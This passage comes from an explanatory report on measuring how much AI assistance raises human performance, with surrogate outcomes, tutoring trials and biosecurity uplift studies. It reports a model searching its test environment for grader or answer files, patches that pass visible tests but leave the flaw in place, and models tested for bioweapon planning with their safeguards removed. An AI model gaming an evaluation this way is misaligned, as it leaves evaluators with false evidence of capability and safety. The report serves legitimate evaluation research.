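The bookkeeping college could fail this requirement even if AI didn't change how passing relates to later success. Suppose clients' accounts have become more complicated since the college gathered its old data, and only 60 percent of trainees who pass now go on to succeed, with or without AI. Then 36 percent succeed without AI and 48 percent with it, so the true effect is 12 points, not the 18 the college predicted. The prediction is too large but has the right sign. Fresh data on recent trainees who never used AI would correct it. Such data would not help with the earlier reversal, because there the relationship changed only for trainees with AI.

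Athey and colleagues prove that a researcher with only the two datasets cannot test either condition, because neither dataset records the arm, the proxy result and the final outcome for the same person. They also show that if the final outcome can take any value, and Prentice's criterion may fail to any degree, the data are consistent with any true effect. A researcher who assumes a limit on how much the treatment affects the final outcome other than through the proxies gets a range instead of a single estimate.

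Using several different kinds of measures makes the assumption easier to believe. One of the paper's examples is a company that uses clicks to judge whether an advertisement sells a product, having learned from informative advertisements that clicks lead to purchases. It then tries a clickbait advertisement, which brings many clicks from people with no interest in the product. Recording time spent on the website as well would expose much of the problem. Another example is "teaching to the test", where a second, different test can show that the gain on the first was narrow.

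### Checks against long-run results

Researchers have tested the method by hiding the later data from long trials and trying to estimate the final result from the earlier data. Athey and colleagues did this with a job-training program for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, that began in the 1980s. Over nine years the program raised the share of participants in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points. An index built from the first six quarters in Riverside, with a formula fitted to three other Californian sites, gave an estimate of 6.1 points. Assuming that the average gain over those six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, almost twice the actual figure, because the benefit faded.

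An index built from only the first quarter gave 1.1 points. So the method needed about a year and a half of data, and the researchers knew this was enough only because they already had the nine-year answer. They recommend that economists build a library of indices that have worked in past trials, for later studies of similar programs to use.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from a two-week surrogate index with two-month results for 1,098 variants of Netflix's personalization algorithms. They led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 percent of the time, although agreement is easier when most variants have no detectable effect. Of the variants the index would have launched, 79 percent also won after two months. Of those that won after two months, the index would have launched 65 percent.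 It never favored a variant that proved significantly harmful. Netflix can accept missing about a third of the good changes because faster tests let it run more of them. A developer deciding whether one model is safe to release can't make up for a mistake that way.

The Netflix proxy was also about as close to the target as a proxy can be, since it was the same measure recorded earlier. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) reports a harder test on nine randomized trials of programs such as cash grants, psychotherapy and deworming in poorer countries, with follow-ups of 5 to 20 years. The average true effect was 0.105 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's results spread, which lets researchers compare effects on different scales.) The index underestimated the true effect by 0.05 to 0.06 on average,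 or about half.

Bernard and colleagues derived their formula from each trial's own control group, which made comparability nearly certain. They attributed much of the shortfall to missing pathways, meaning program effects that the early surveys didn't record. Using every available measure instead of the single best-correlated one reduced the average error only from 0.059 to 0.049. However, the index estimates were much more precise than the long-run trial estimates, with standard errors about half as large.

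They suggest that researchers can treat a surrogate estimate as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. This is sensible for cash grants, where the effects the surveys miss are probably benefits too. It would be dangerous for AI assistance, because a pass rate may miss a loss of skill and so overstate the benefit, as in the bookkeeping example.

Libraries of tested indices are also less reliable when the treatment keeps changing. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* tests a language model's predictions as a surrogate for human behavior. The researchers asked the model how often people would click on different news headlines and compared its answers with real tests of those headlines. The raw predictions recovered 39 percent of the true effect. Machine-learning corrections fitted to past tests closed the gap, but a simple linear correction did not. The researchers warn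 that the conditions behind such corrections can never be proved for a new treatment, and that they become less believable the more the treatment differs from earlier ones. A new model, or an agent that replaces a chatbot, may differ a great deal from the tools people used when the old data were collected.

### Why AI assistance tends to break the link

Many proxies predict an outcome without causing it. For example, clear thinkers tended to write good essays and to do well later in work that needed clear thinking. A teacher could infer the skill from the essay as long as the skill was the only practical way to produce one. An AI system can write the essay directly, so a student's mark can rise without any change in the student's thinking, and the essay is no longer a reliable sign of the skill.

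Job training and cash grants had no comparable shortcut. People in Riverside could not be recorded as employed without having a job, so early employment kept roughly its usual meaning. AI assistance, by contrast, directly affects the outputs researchers like to record, such as finished text, working code or correct answers.

Whether this matters depends on the target outcome. A company that only wants translations, and will always have AI to check them, may not care how much its translators know. The housing office is in between, because its caseworkers will have the assistant every day and a loss of unaided skill matters only in the cases the assistant handles badly. Before AI, a trainee who decided a tidy application correctly probably knew the rules well enough to cope when a payslip was missing. A correct decision made with the assistant is weaker evidence of that, and the office most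 needs its caseworkers to know the rules when a payslip is missing.

Schools are a good place to see a proxy stop tracking the real outcome, because they assign work mainly so that students learn by doing it, and they can later test students without AI.

### Practice scores and exam scores

The best-known demonstration is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), a randomized trial run in the fall of 2023 with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. The trial included four 90-minute math sessions across about 50 classrooms in grades 9 to 11 (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). One group practiced with a chat interface much like ordinary ChatGPT, another used a version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints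 but avoided giving answers, and the control group used its usual materials, such as the textbook. Afterwards everyone took a test without AI.

KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than students who practiced alone, but scored 17 percent worse on the test. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127 percent more practice problems, but did no better on the test than those who practiced alone.

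The hint-giving tutor ranked first on practice scores, the ordinary chatbot second and no AI last. On the test, the tutor and no AI tied, and the chatbot came last. The chatbot therefore raised practice scores but lowered test scores, as in the last row of the bookkeeping table. The tutor raised practice scores by a very large amount but had no detectable benefit on the test, as in the third row. A larger gain on the proxy didn't always go with a larger effect on learning.

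Bastani and colleagues suggest that students used the chatbot as a "crutch". That would explain why the safeguards removed most of the harm, though the tutor's hints may also have helped students finish problems they couldn't yet do alone.

### The 2026 tutoring trials

Later trials mostly judged AI by grades or exams instead of practice work, with mixed results. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. They randomly assigned instructors to teach with or without an AI tutor built into the course website, then tracked final grades and website activity for a semester. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and website activity by 0.90. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29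 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The losses were larger among students who were the first in their families to attend college.

It seems unlikely that the tutor caused the whole fall by itself. Playtech's *AI la facultate*, a Romanian news report on the trial, gives a same-course fall of 4.12 points on a 100-point scale and says that only 14.6 percent of students with access ever opened the tutor. If the tutor had harmed only those students, they would have had to lose about 28 points each. Either its presence changed how other students or their instructors behaved, or part of the gap came from chance differences among a small number of instructors. The trial estimates the effect of offering a tutor under those conditions, and is much weaker evidence about the effect of using one.

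In Maryland, website activity and grades both fell, so the short-term and final measures agreed. But students with the tutor handed in their assignments at about the same rate, so a designer who had chosen submitted work as the proxy would have seen no effect. Website activity is an awkward proxy too, since a student who gets a quick answer from an AI may click less without learning less.

A larger trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), found the opposite pattern. Researchers encouraged instructors to design their own AI tools and tested the tools with 7,200 students over three semesters. Students in the AI arm did better on proctored, in-person exams, but their course activity and satisfaction did not change. Using course activity or satisfaction as the proxy would have wrongly suggested that the tools did nothing.

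It also matters who does the marking. Alp Sungu and his colleagues gave a random half of 193 teachers at a Turkish private school chain an AI assistant for preparing lessons. KIRO 7's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* reports that after ten weeks those teachers' students found their classes less interesting and enjoyable. Average scores on standardized exams from outside the schools did not change, but scores fell among students whose teachers had been getting weaker results beforehand. A change in how the teachers graded could not have caused that fall, because outsiders set the exams. In Maryland the outcome was course grades, which depend partly on how each instructor marks.

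Among these trials, the early and later measures differed most in Turkey, where students produced the practice answers with the AI's help and then took the test without it. Activity records were unreliable in a less predictable way. They moved with grades in Maryland but stayed flat at the 19 universities while exam scores rose. A designer choosing a proxy should therefore give more weight to the parts of it that the AI couldn't produce without the participant.

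An unaided exam is still a proxy for what schools hope to achieve. As a World Bank blog post points out, researchers usually report gains in test scores but want to know whether children will find better jobs as adults. Economists can estimate that with a surrogate index, but the records linking exam scores to wages come from people who started work before AI could do much of what the exams test. If employers now pay less for those skills, or more for the ability to spot an AI system's mistakes, an index built on the old records will mispredict wages even for a student who learned everything without AI.

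## Choosing the task: written answers, simulations or hands-on work

The kind of task is the main factor in how much of the recorded result an AI system can produce without the participant, as the chatbot did in the Turkish classrooms. The options, from least to most realistic, are to question the model on its own, ask people to answer questions, ask them to write a plan that experts grade, put them in a simulated environment, and have them do the physical work.

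Realism usually costs money and time, and a slow study may end up describing a model that people have stopped using. The housing office would face this choice:

| Task | Example | What it leaves out | Cost and speed | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | The assistant answers 200 questions about the rulebook | The user, and any comparison | Cheapest; easy to repeat for each new model | Too high if users get less out of the model than testers do; too low if users add something |
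| People answering questions | Trainees answer the same questions | Acting on the answers | Moderate | Usually too high, because chatbots are good at answering questions |
| Graded plans | Trainees write how they would handle a difficult claim | Carrying out the plan and fixing what goes wrong | Slow, because experts must grade | Either way, depending on the graders |
| Simulation | Trainees process invented claims in a copy of the office's software | Whatever the designers did not build | Expensive to build, cheap to reuse | Often too high, because results are easy to check and nobody interferes |
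| Hands-on work | Trainees decide real claims under supervision | Long practice and, in safety research, the dangerous version of the task | Slowest | Often too low, because trials are short and beginners fail |

### The model on its own

Reflection AI tested Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download, and 12 competing models on 503 biology questions, asking each question three times (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The questions came from four tests, and Beam beat the human experts' reference score on all of them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which gives credit only for selecting all the correct statements and no incorrect ones, Beam scored 52 percent and the experts scored 21 percent.

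No trial with participants could compare 13 models so quickly. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a research team has to recruit new participants when reviewers ask for results on another model.

But these scores no longer work well as a warning. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* showed that models had exceeded the expert baseline on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind and were approaching perfect scores. Once almost every new model passes, the tests can't help anyone decide which model needs stronger safeguards.

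A test of the model alone also has no control group, so it can't measure uplift. Testers who want to draw conclusions about people have to assume how a user would perform. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it used a "well-elicited model", one that testers have pushed to do its best, as a stand-in for a novice with AI help. Anthropic would have been concerned if the model had matched or beaten experts on more than 80 percent of 33 questions, but Opus 4 beat them on only 17.

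Each scoring rule assumes a certain level of skill in the user. On another set of biology questions, Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average, but 0.81 when the testers kept only the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic relied on the average because an attacker would not know which attempts were right. That is reasonable for novices, but experts can often recognize a good answer, so the average is probably too low for them.

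### People answering questions

Real users can do much worse than the imaginary user. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on eight sets of computer-based tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten participants without a science background worked for two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, with or without AI. Those with AI could use several leading 2025 models and compare their answers.

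After statistical adjustment, novices' accuracy was about 5 percent without AI and just over 17 percent with it. That is about three and a half times as high, though novices with AI still got more than four answers in five wrong. The headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that interval is for an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and they rose about fourfold, from roughly 0.05 to 0.21.

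The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 0.25 and the models alone scored 0.49. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants trusted the models too little. Most participants tried to check the answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Testing only the models would have nearly doubled the estimate of what novices could do with AI, though the models' score might still be a fair guess at what novices could do after a few years' practice.

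Novices with AI did outscore the best model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, by 0.28 to 0.21. Zhang and colleagues credit the back-and-forth between person and model. Leaked answers may also have helped. A few participants found the exam's questions posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. Either way, a designer can't assume that people with AI will fail wherever the model alone fails.

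On one of the eight task sets, Long-Form Virology, AI made no detectable difference: participants scored 0.58 without it and 0.53 with it. The researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper behind the task, so participants had to interpret the paper but not find it. If AI helps mainly with finding the paper, handing it out removes most of the uplift. Designers should list what they give participants and ask whether the people in the threat model, or next year's caseworkers, would have it too.

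### Plans that experts grade

Writing a plan requires participants to combine many answers into one course of action. Two early biosecurity trials used this task, and both are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models from 2023. In RAND's 2024 trial, 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with the internet and some with the internet and a language model, and the viability of their plans did not differ significantly. OpenAI's 2024 trial compared 50 experts and 50 students with and without GPT-4 and found at most a mild uplift, which was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Both summaries come from Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

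Anthropic ran a similar trial in 2025, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric of key steps. The control group averaged 25 percent, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42 percent, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 percent. Anthropic reported these as uplifts of 1.70 and 2.53 times.

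Every participant also made at least one critical error, so a score of 63 percent did not mean that a plan would work.

Before the trial, Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. But with a control group score of 25 percent, even perfect plans in the AI group would give a ratio of only 4, so the trial could not have reached the upper threshold. Anthropic also set a threshold of 0.8 for "raw uplift". If that means the gap between the two scores, the trial could not have reached it either, since the largest possible gap was 0.75. Although the result of 2.53 was below 2.8, Anthropic judged it too close to the threshold to rule out the higher risk level and released Opus 4 with stronger protections. Designers can avoid unreachable thresholds by first calculating which results are possible given the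 control group's likely score.

Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger trial, with 527 people who had limited training in the relevant science. One group wrote a plan with an unreleased AI model, a second wrote one with only internet search, and a third wrote a plan with search on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. This design allowed the model's effect on writing a plan to be measured separately from its effect on improving one. In at least one of the four weapon domains, both effects were statistically significant but in opposite directions.

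The researchers counted an uplift as material if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested. In all four domains, graders rated some of the model's instruction as expert-level, for between 19 and 69 percent of plans. Good instruction therefore did not guarantee uplift over using a search engine.

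Grading made the trial expensive. Participants produced about 700 plans, and at least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorist or criminal operations rated each one, for a total of at least 2,800 sets of ratings. The two kinds of expert often disagreed widely. For biological plans, the technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6 percent and the operational experts at 19.6 percent. The researchers' threshold, based on past plots, was 4 percent, and biology fell below it only because they used the lower of the two averages.

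No one can tell which panel was closer to the truth, because no one is allowed to carry out the plans. The difference between arms is more trustworthy than the absolute ratings, as long as graders are equally harsh or generous to both arms. But AI may change how plans read, and so how graders score them. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with AI were about 38 words longer on average and more often contained step-by-step lists. A grader who doesn't know which arm a plan came from may still guess, or may mistake good organization for sound content. Gupta and colleagues had staff remove phrases such as "the LLM told me" from the plans, but this doesn't remove differences in style. Designers could ask graders to guess each plan's arm after scoring it, and check how often they were right.

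Graders also need to know how to treat the time limit. Gupta and colleagues told theirs not to penalize brief notes if the writer could probably have added the detail with more time, because a real attacker might spend weeks or months on a plan. This makes the task more realistic, but graders have to guess what each participant would have added.

Reflection AI used a written plan as the task in a 20-person trial that informed its decision to release Beam. Participants had no science degree and no education beyond undergraduate level. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing model whose weights are also public. Each had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, relying only on the assigned model. An expert scored the plans. Fourteen weighted pass-or-fail items made up 80 percent of the mark, and the other 20 percent depended on how far the plan got through the required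 stages in order.

The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, so both medians were zero. One Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi mean would have been about 1.1.

Reflection AI lists several limits of the trial. The sample was small enough for one person to move an average, the difference was not statistically significant, and the trial covered only one virus. No laboratory tested the plans, so the trial could not measure practical skill, troubleshooting or access to materials. The rubric deliberately left out several key items so that it would not be dangerous itself, which meant that even a perfect score would not have shown that a plan was complete.

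The company concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no group without AI, so it measured only the difference between two models. Even on that difference, the evidence is weak. If a quarter of all such novices could write a high-scoring plan with Beam, a group of ten would still produce no such plans about one time in eighteen.

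Beam and Kimi K3 had scored 61 and 60 percent on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, about twice the experts' reference score of 31 percent. Yet 17 of the 20 people who used them scored zero in the trial. Five hours may have been too short, the rubric too strict or the users too inexperienced to benefit much from the models. We can't tell from the trial which of these explanations is right, but the results show that a model's test score may be a poor guide to what a beginner will do with it.

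### Simulated environments

In a simulation, participants make something, and a computer checks whether it works. The Fragment Design task in the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, for example, has automated checks and gives no partial credit. Zhang and colleagues found their largest gap between arms on this task, where novices with AI scored 0.78 and those without it scored 0.17. Working alone, Beam passed 23 of the 28 attempts it completed. Reflection AI warns that passing the checks does not show that a design would work in a laboratory.

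Automated checks are fast and score both arms the same way, but a simulation can contain shortcuts that the real world lacks. Reflection AI's researchers saw Beam searching the test environment for files whose names suggested a grader or expected answers. It found none, but if it had, the checks might have recorded successes that would be impossible in a real setting.

Simulations can be most realistic in cybersecurity, because the real target is also software. But an expert running a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that the team's big worry was whether its lab environments resembled the real world: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?"

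Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, addressed this worry by setting rules for which tasks to include. They are studying whether AI helps programmers repair security flaws. Each flaw had to belong to a class on one of two standard industry lists of the most serious weaknesses, and the code had to come from a real open-source project. The researchers also checked that a person could finish the repair without AI in the time allowed.

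These rules make the flaws realistic, but not the rest of the job. Each task fits in one file and uses only Python's standard library, because the code runs inside a web browser. A professional might have to understand thousands of files, and would rarely have a 30-minute limit. The researchers applied the rules themselves, and asking working security engineers to rate the tasks would have been a stronger test.

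The researchers' best protection against a misleading result is a set of hidden tests. Participants can run the visible tests as often as they like, so a programmer or an AI system could produce a patch that passes them but leaves the flaw in place. The hidden tests run once, at the end, and try other ways of exploiting the same flaw. The researchers expect AI to cause more of these "fake fixes". In a pilot with eight doctoral students, both fake fixes came from people working without AI, but 16 submissions per condition were too few to draw a conclusion. The main trial, with 60 freelance developers, had not yet taken place.

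RAND's cybersecurity trial remains stronger evidence on attack skills than a smaller study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), whose realistic environment doesn't make up for its weak comparison. Researchers rebuilt the environment of an earlier hacking contest and compared one person using an AI tool with the 29 people who had competed in it. They can't tell how much of the result came from the tool, the person's talent or nearly a year of participation in the study.

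### Hands-on work

Hands-on tasks include difficulties that written tasks leave out. Anthropic calls written trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real events, which also depend on access to materials, persistence and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. The experts Anthropic surveyed agreed that tacit knowledge matters, but some thought that others overstate it as a barrier, and a written trial can't settle that disagreement.

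Gupta and colleagues' survey of earlier studies includes a laboratory trial with 153 novices that found no significant uplift on its main measure. In the same year, Zhang and colleagues reported fourfold odds on computer tasks. The kind of task probably explains part of the difference, but the trials also differed in their participants and scoring.

Two earlier laboratory studies in the survey had 8 and 10 participants, enough to detect only a very large effect. Small samples are common because each participant needs equipment, supervision and days or weeks of time. When Reflection AI reported on Beam, it was only beginning its own laboratory trials, which were meant for more capable models.

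Hands-on trials are more likely to miss a real uplift than to show a false one, because beginners may fail in both arms and a few weeks leave little time to learn. Employers have an easier choice because their hands-on task is the job itself, as in METR's trial with open-source developers. For the housing office, supervised decisions on real claims might cost little more than a good simulation.

### Which routes participants may take

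Tasks more complicated than answering a question can usually be done in several ways. A caseworker can check an applicant's income by reading payslips, calling the employer or searching a government database. If the trial provides only payslips, it won't measure any help the assistant would give with the other two methods.

Several of the 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed worried about how realistic the tasks in misuse studies are. Restricting the routes participants can take makes the tasks less realistic and limits any null result to the routes studied. The interviewees had direct experience of this problem, but most worked at universities or research institutes and only one at an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how developers handle it.

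A study that tests only one route to a goal can badly misestimate uplift. Suppose a group has a 10 percent chance of succeeding by route A and a 4 percent chance by route B, so without AI it takes route A. AI doesn't help with A but raises the chance of success by B to 20 percent. A trial of A would show no uplift, and a trial of B would show a fivefold uplift. A group that is free to choose would switch from A to B when it has AI, so its chance of success would rise from 10 to 20 percent, a twofold uplift.

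The calculation assumes that the group knows which route is best, but AI might also help the group choose it. Gupta and colleagues could not observe such help because they fixed the weapon type, the material and the target in advance. Fixing these let them compare plans within each domain on the same scale. If participants had chosen freely, the experts would have had to grade many different plans, with few participants on each route.

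One compromise is to let a small pilot group choose their own routes with and without AI, then study the most common route in each arm. That takes at least two tasks. Researchers who can run only one should pick the route that people with AI would most likely take, and also estimate how well people without AI would do by their own preferred route. Paskov and colleagues consider restricted routes defensible only if researchers specify the restrictions, report them openly and match them to the research question.

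### Shared task libraries

Building a realistic task is expensive, and most teams start from nothing. Some interviewees proposed that several organizations contribute tasks to shared libraries, which would spread the cost and make results easier to compare. At present, readers sometimes can't tell what participants did. One expert complained that companies may not state, in the documents they publish with their models, whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something.

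Paskov and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, which is that researchers who share a library may come to prefer what is measurable over what is meaningful. There is already some evidence of this in biosecurity. Anthropic, Zhang and colleagues, and Reflection AI all used the Virology Capabilities Test, which is easy to share because a computer can mark it. It has become a common reference point even though it tests knowledge rather than the ability to carry anything out. Reflection AI used only the 107 text-only questions and left out the 172 that require images, so even a shared test doesn't guarantee comparable scores.

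Sharing tasks also makes leaks more likely. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found questions from two public tests online, and public questions may also be in a model's training data. A library therefore needs private tasks and regular replacements, which reduces the savings from sharing.

A mixed design keeps much of the benefit. Each study would include one shared task, for comparison with other studies, and at least one task built for the decision at hand, which should carry more weight when the results differ. The housing office could borrow a standard office-work exercise for the shared task, but it would need its own claims for the other, including some with missing payslips.

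## Scoring success: pass rates, milestones and partial progress

Suppose the housing office gives each trainee three invented claims, one of them with a missing payslip. It still has to define success. It could pass only the trainees who decide all three claims correctly, which would make the outcome a composite. It could report a pass rate for each claim. It could set a milestone, a criterion for partial success, such as calculating the applicant's income correctly. Or it could list the steps in handling a claim, from opening the file to sending the letter, and record how far each trainee gets.

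The composite comes closest to what the office wants to know, because it needs caseworkers who can handle every kind of claim. But if nearly everyone fails, the trial can't show a difference between the arms, a problem called a floor effect. Suppose the assistant makes trainees 25 percent more likely to pass. If 55 percent of the control arm passes, the office needs about 190 people in each arm to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain. If 5 percent passes, it needs about 5,300. The office can use an easier measure with fewer people, but it then has to assume that trainees who pass the easier measure are also more likely to pass the composite.

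### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

One laboratory trial used all four kinds of measure on the same people. Active Site, a nonprofit research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it in the summer of 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with goals but no instructions for meeting them.

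The trial had five tasks: micropipetting (a warm-up), cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The middle three made up a "core sequence" modeled on building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless virus.

Everyone had four hours of general training in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to the internet alone and 77 to the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Firewalls blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the control arm, and neither arm could message anyone for help.

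Participants handed in samples under code names, and assessors received mixed batches from both arms. This blinding is more reliable than any possible with written plans, because assessors could recognize a chatbot's prose in a plan but not in a cell count.

### Passing all three core tasks

Active Site chose passing all three core tasks as the main outcome because a person who failed any one of them could not make a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI passed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

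That interval is consistent with a tool that cuts success by three quarters and with one that multiplies it by two and a half. Only nine people succeeded, far fewer than the planners had assumed, and two more successes in the AI arm would have raised the ratio to 1.18. It would have been hard to run a trial large enough to fix this imprecision. The actual trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a post for METR (2026) by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors.

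### Passing one task at a time

Single tasks gave the researchers more successes to compare.

| Task | Passed, internet only | Passed, with AI | Reached milestone, internet only | Reached milestone, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | – | – |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 64% | 75% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 24% | 29% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 13% | 13% |
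| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 9% | 18% |

The AI arm had the higher pass rate on four of the five tasks, but no difference was statistically significant among all participants. Cell culture came closest to significance, with pass rates of 68.8 percent in the AI arm and 55.3 percent in the other arm. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favor would occur 5.9 percent of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, and that probability was 2.5 percent, below the usual 5 percent threshold for significance.

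Hong and colleagues conclude that AI "did improve cell culture performance", but "probably improved" would be safer. Comparing only people who attended fully can undo the randomization, because AI may affect who keeps coming. However, equal numbers (64) stayed in each arm. The researchers also tested only for an effect in AI's favor, which roughly halves the p-value compared with a two-sided test. They didn't adjust for testing several tasks, reasoning that each involves a distinct skill. With five independent tests and no real effects, at least one would be statistically significant by chance about 23 percent of the time.

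Single tasks are also, in Active Site's words, "less direct proxies" for end-to-end success. Ninety-five people passed cell culture, but only nine passed the core sequence.

The composite pass rate cannot be calculated from the pass rates of the separate tasks. Multiplying the three core pass rates predicts that 1.2 percent of the internet arm and 2.0 percent of the AI arm would pass all three tasks. The actual rates were several times higher, because the same capable people tended to pass several tasks, and the AI arm was slightly behind the internet arm. Risk models multiply the success rates of steps along an attack path, which gives the right answer only if each step's rate is for people who have already passed the earlier steps.

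The trial also barred participants from attempting virus production until they had succeeded with cell culture, so some of the people whom the table lists as failing virus production never had the chance to try it. Among those who passed cell culture, 26 percent of the AI arm and 21 percent of the internet arm went on to pass virus production. Part of AI's apparent help with virus production therefore came from its help with cell culture.

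### Combining the tasks in one estimate

After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. The model gives each participant a general skill level and each task a difficulty. It also assumes that AI has similar effects on the different tasks, so the estimated effect for a task with few passes draws on results from the others.

From this they estimated that AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to pass another typical task of this kind. The 95 percent credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95 percent probability if the model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. (The composite's interval also ends at 2.62, by coincidence.) Under the model, the probability of any benefit is about 85 percent.

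For the core sequence, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32, while the raw count gave 0.79. Because there were only nine successes, the model's estimate depends heavily on the other results. That is reasonable if AI helps in much the same way across laboratory work. But participants got useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the AI models and often got wrong answers for molecular cloning, so AI's effects may vary more between tasks than can be detected with only five.

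### Milestones and steps

A pass/fail score is the same for someone who nearly finished and someone who never started. The trial's milestones recorded partial progress on each of the four main tasks. The AI arm led on three of them and was level on virus production, but again no difference was statistically significant.

The virus production milestone shows how a partial score can go wrong. In the AI arm, 14 people passed the task but only 10 reached its milestone, so at least four passed without reaching it. The milestone and the pass mark relied on different measurements, and after the trial the researchers cut the pass mark to a fifth of its original level to match what their own staff could achieve. Designers can catch this problem in a pilot by checking whether anyone passes without reaching the milestone.

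Hong and colleagues then divided the four tasks into 22 steps, from starting work to passing, and recorded the furthest step each person reached. A larger share of the AI arm reached 21 of the 22. The exception was the final step of molecular cloning. (Active Site's shorter summary counts 17 steps, with AI ahead at 16 and the same exception.)

A lead at 21 of 22 steps is much weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses. Anyone who reaches step five is also counted at steps one to four, so if a few more people in one arm start a task, that arm can lead at every step. The same people also attempted all the tasks, so an arm that by chance got slightly abler participants would tend to lead on all of them. In the AI arm, 12 people had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with 3 in the internet arm, although the researchers' overall test found no significant imbalance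 in education.

To summarize the steps, the researchers used an ordinal model, which is for outcomes that have an order but no fixed distance between them. It compares the two arms' odds of reaching each step. It assumes that AI multiplies the odds by the same factor at every step of a task, and estimates that factor from all the steps together. In cell culture, the odds of reaching the milestone were about 1.7 times as high with AI (58 to 19) as without it (49 to 27), and the odds of passing were about 1.8 times as high (53 to 24 with AI, 42 to 34 without). The ordinal model is more sensitive than a pass rate because it also uses the differences among people who failed.

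For each of the four tasks, the model estimated a probability of between 81 and 96 percent that AI helped people get further. It assumes that a single factor describes AI's effect across a whole task, which fits cell culture well but not molecular cloning. In molecular cloning, the odds of reaching the milestone were about 1.3 times as high with AI, but the odds of passing were about 0.8 times as high. A single factor hides that reversal, and its estimate depends mostly on the early steps because most of the steps come early.

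### Does getting further mean finishing?

A good argument for counting steps is that a determined person could carry on after the eight-week trial, and someone one step from the end is more likely to finish than someone who never worked out how to begin. Many novices give up at the start, when they have to choose an approach and identify what they need. If AI gets them past that point, some will eventually finish.

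The argument against using milestones is that AI may help people reach one without making them any more likely to finish. By Prentice's criterion, if a milestone is a good stand-in for passing, people who reach it should be equally likely to pass in both arms. This can be checked with the trial's counts for three tasks.

| Passed, among those who reached the milestone | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
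| Cell culture | 42 of 49 (86%) | 53 of 58 (91%) |
| Molecular cloning | 14 of 18 (78%) | 12 of 22 (55%) |
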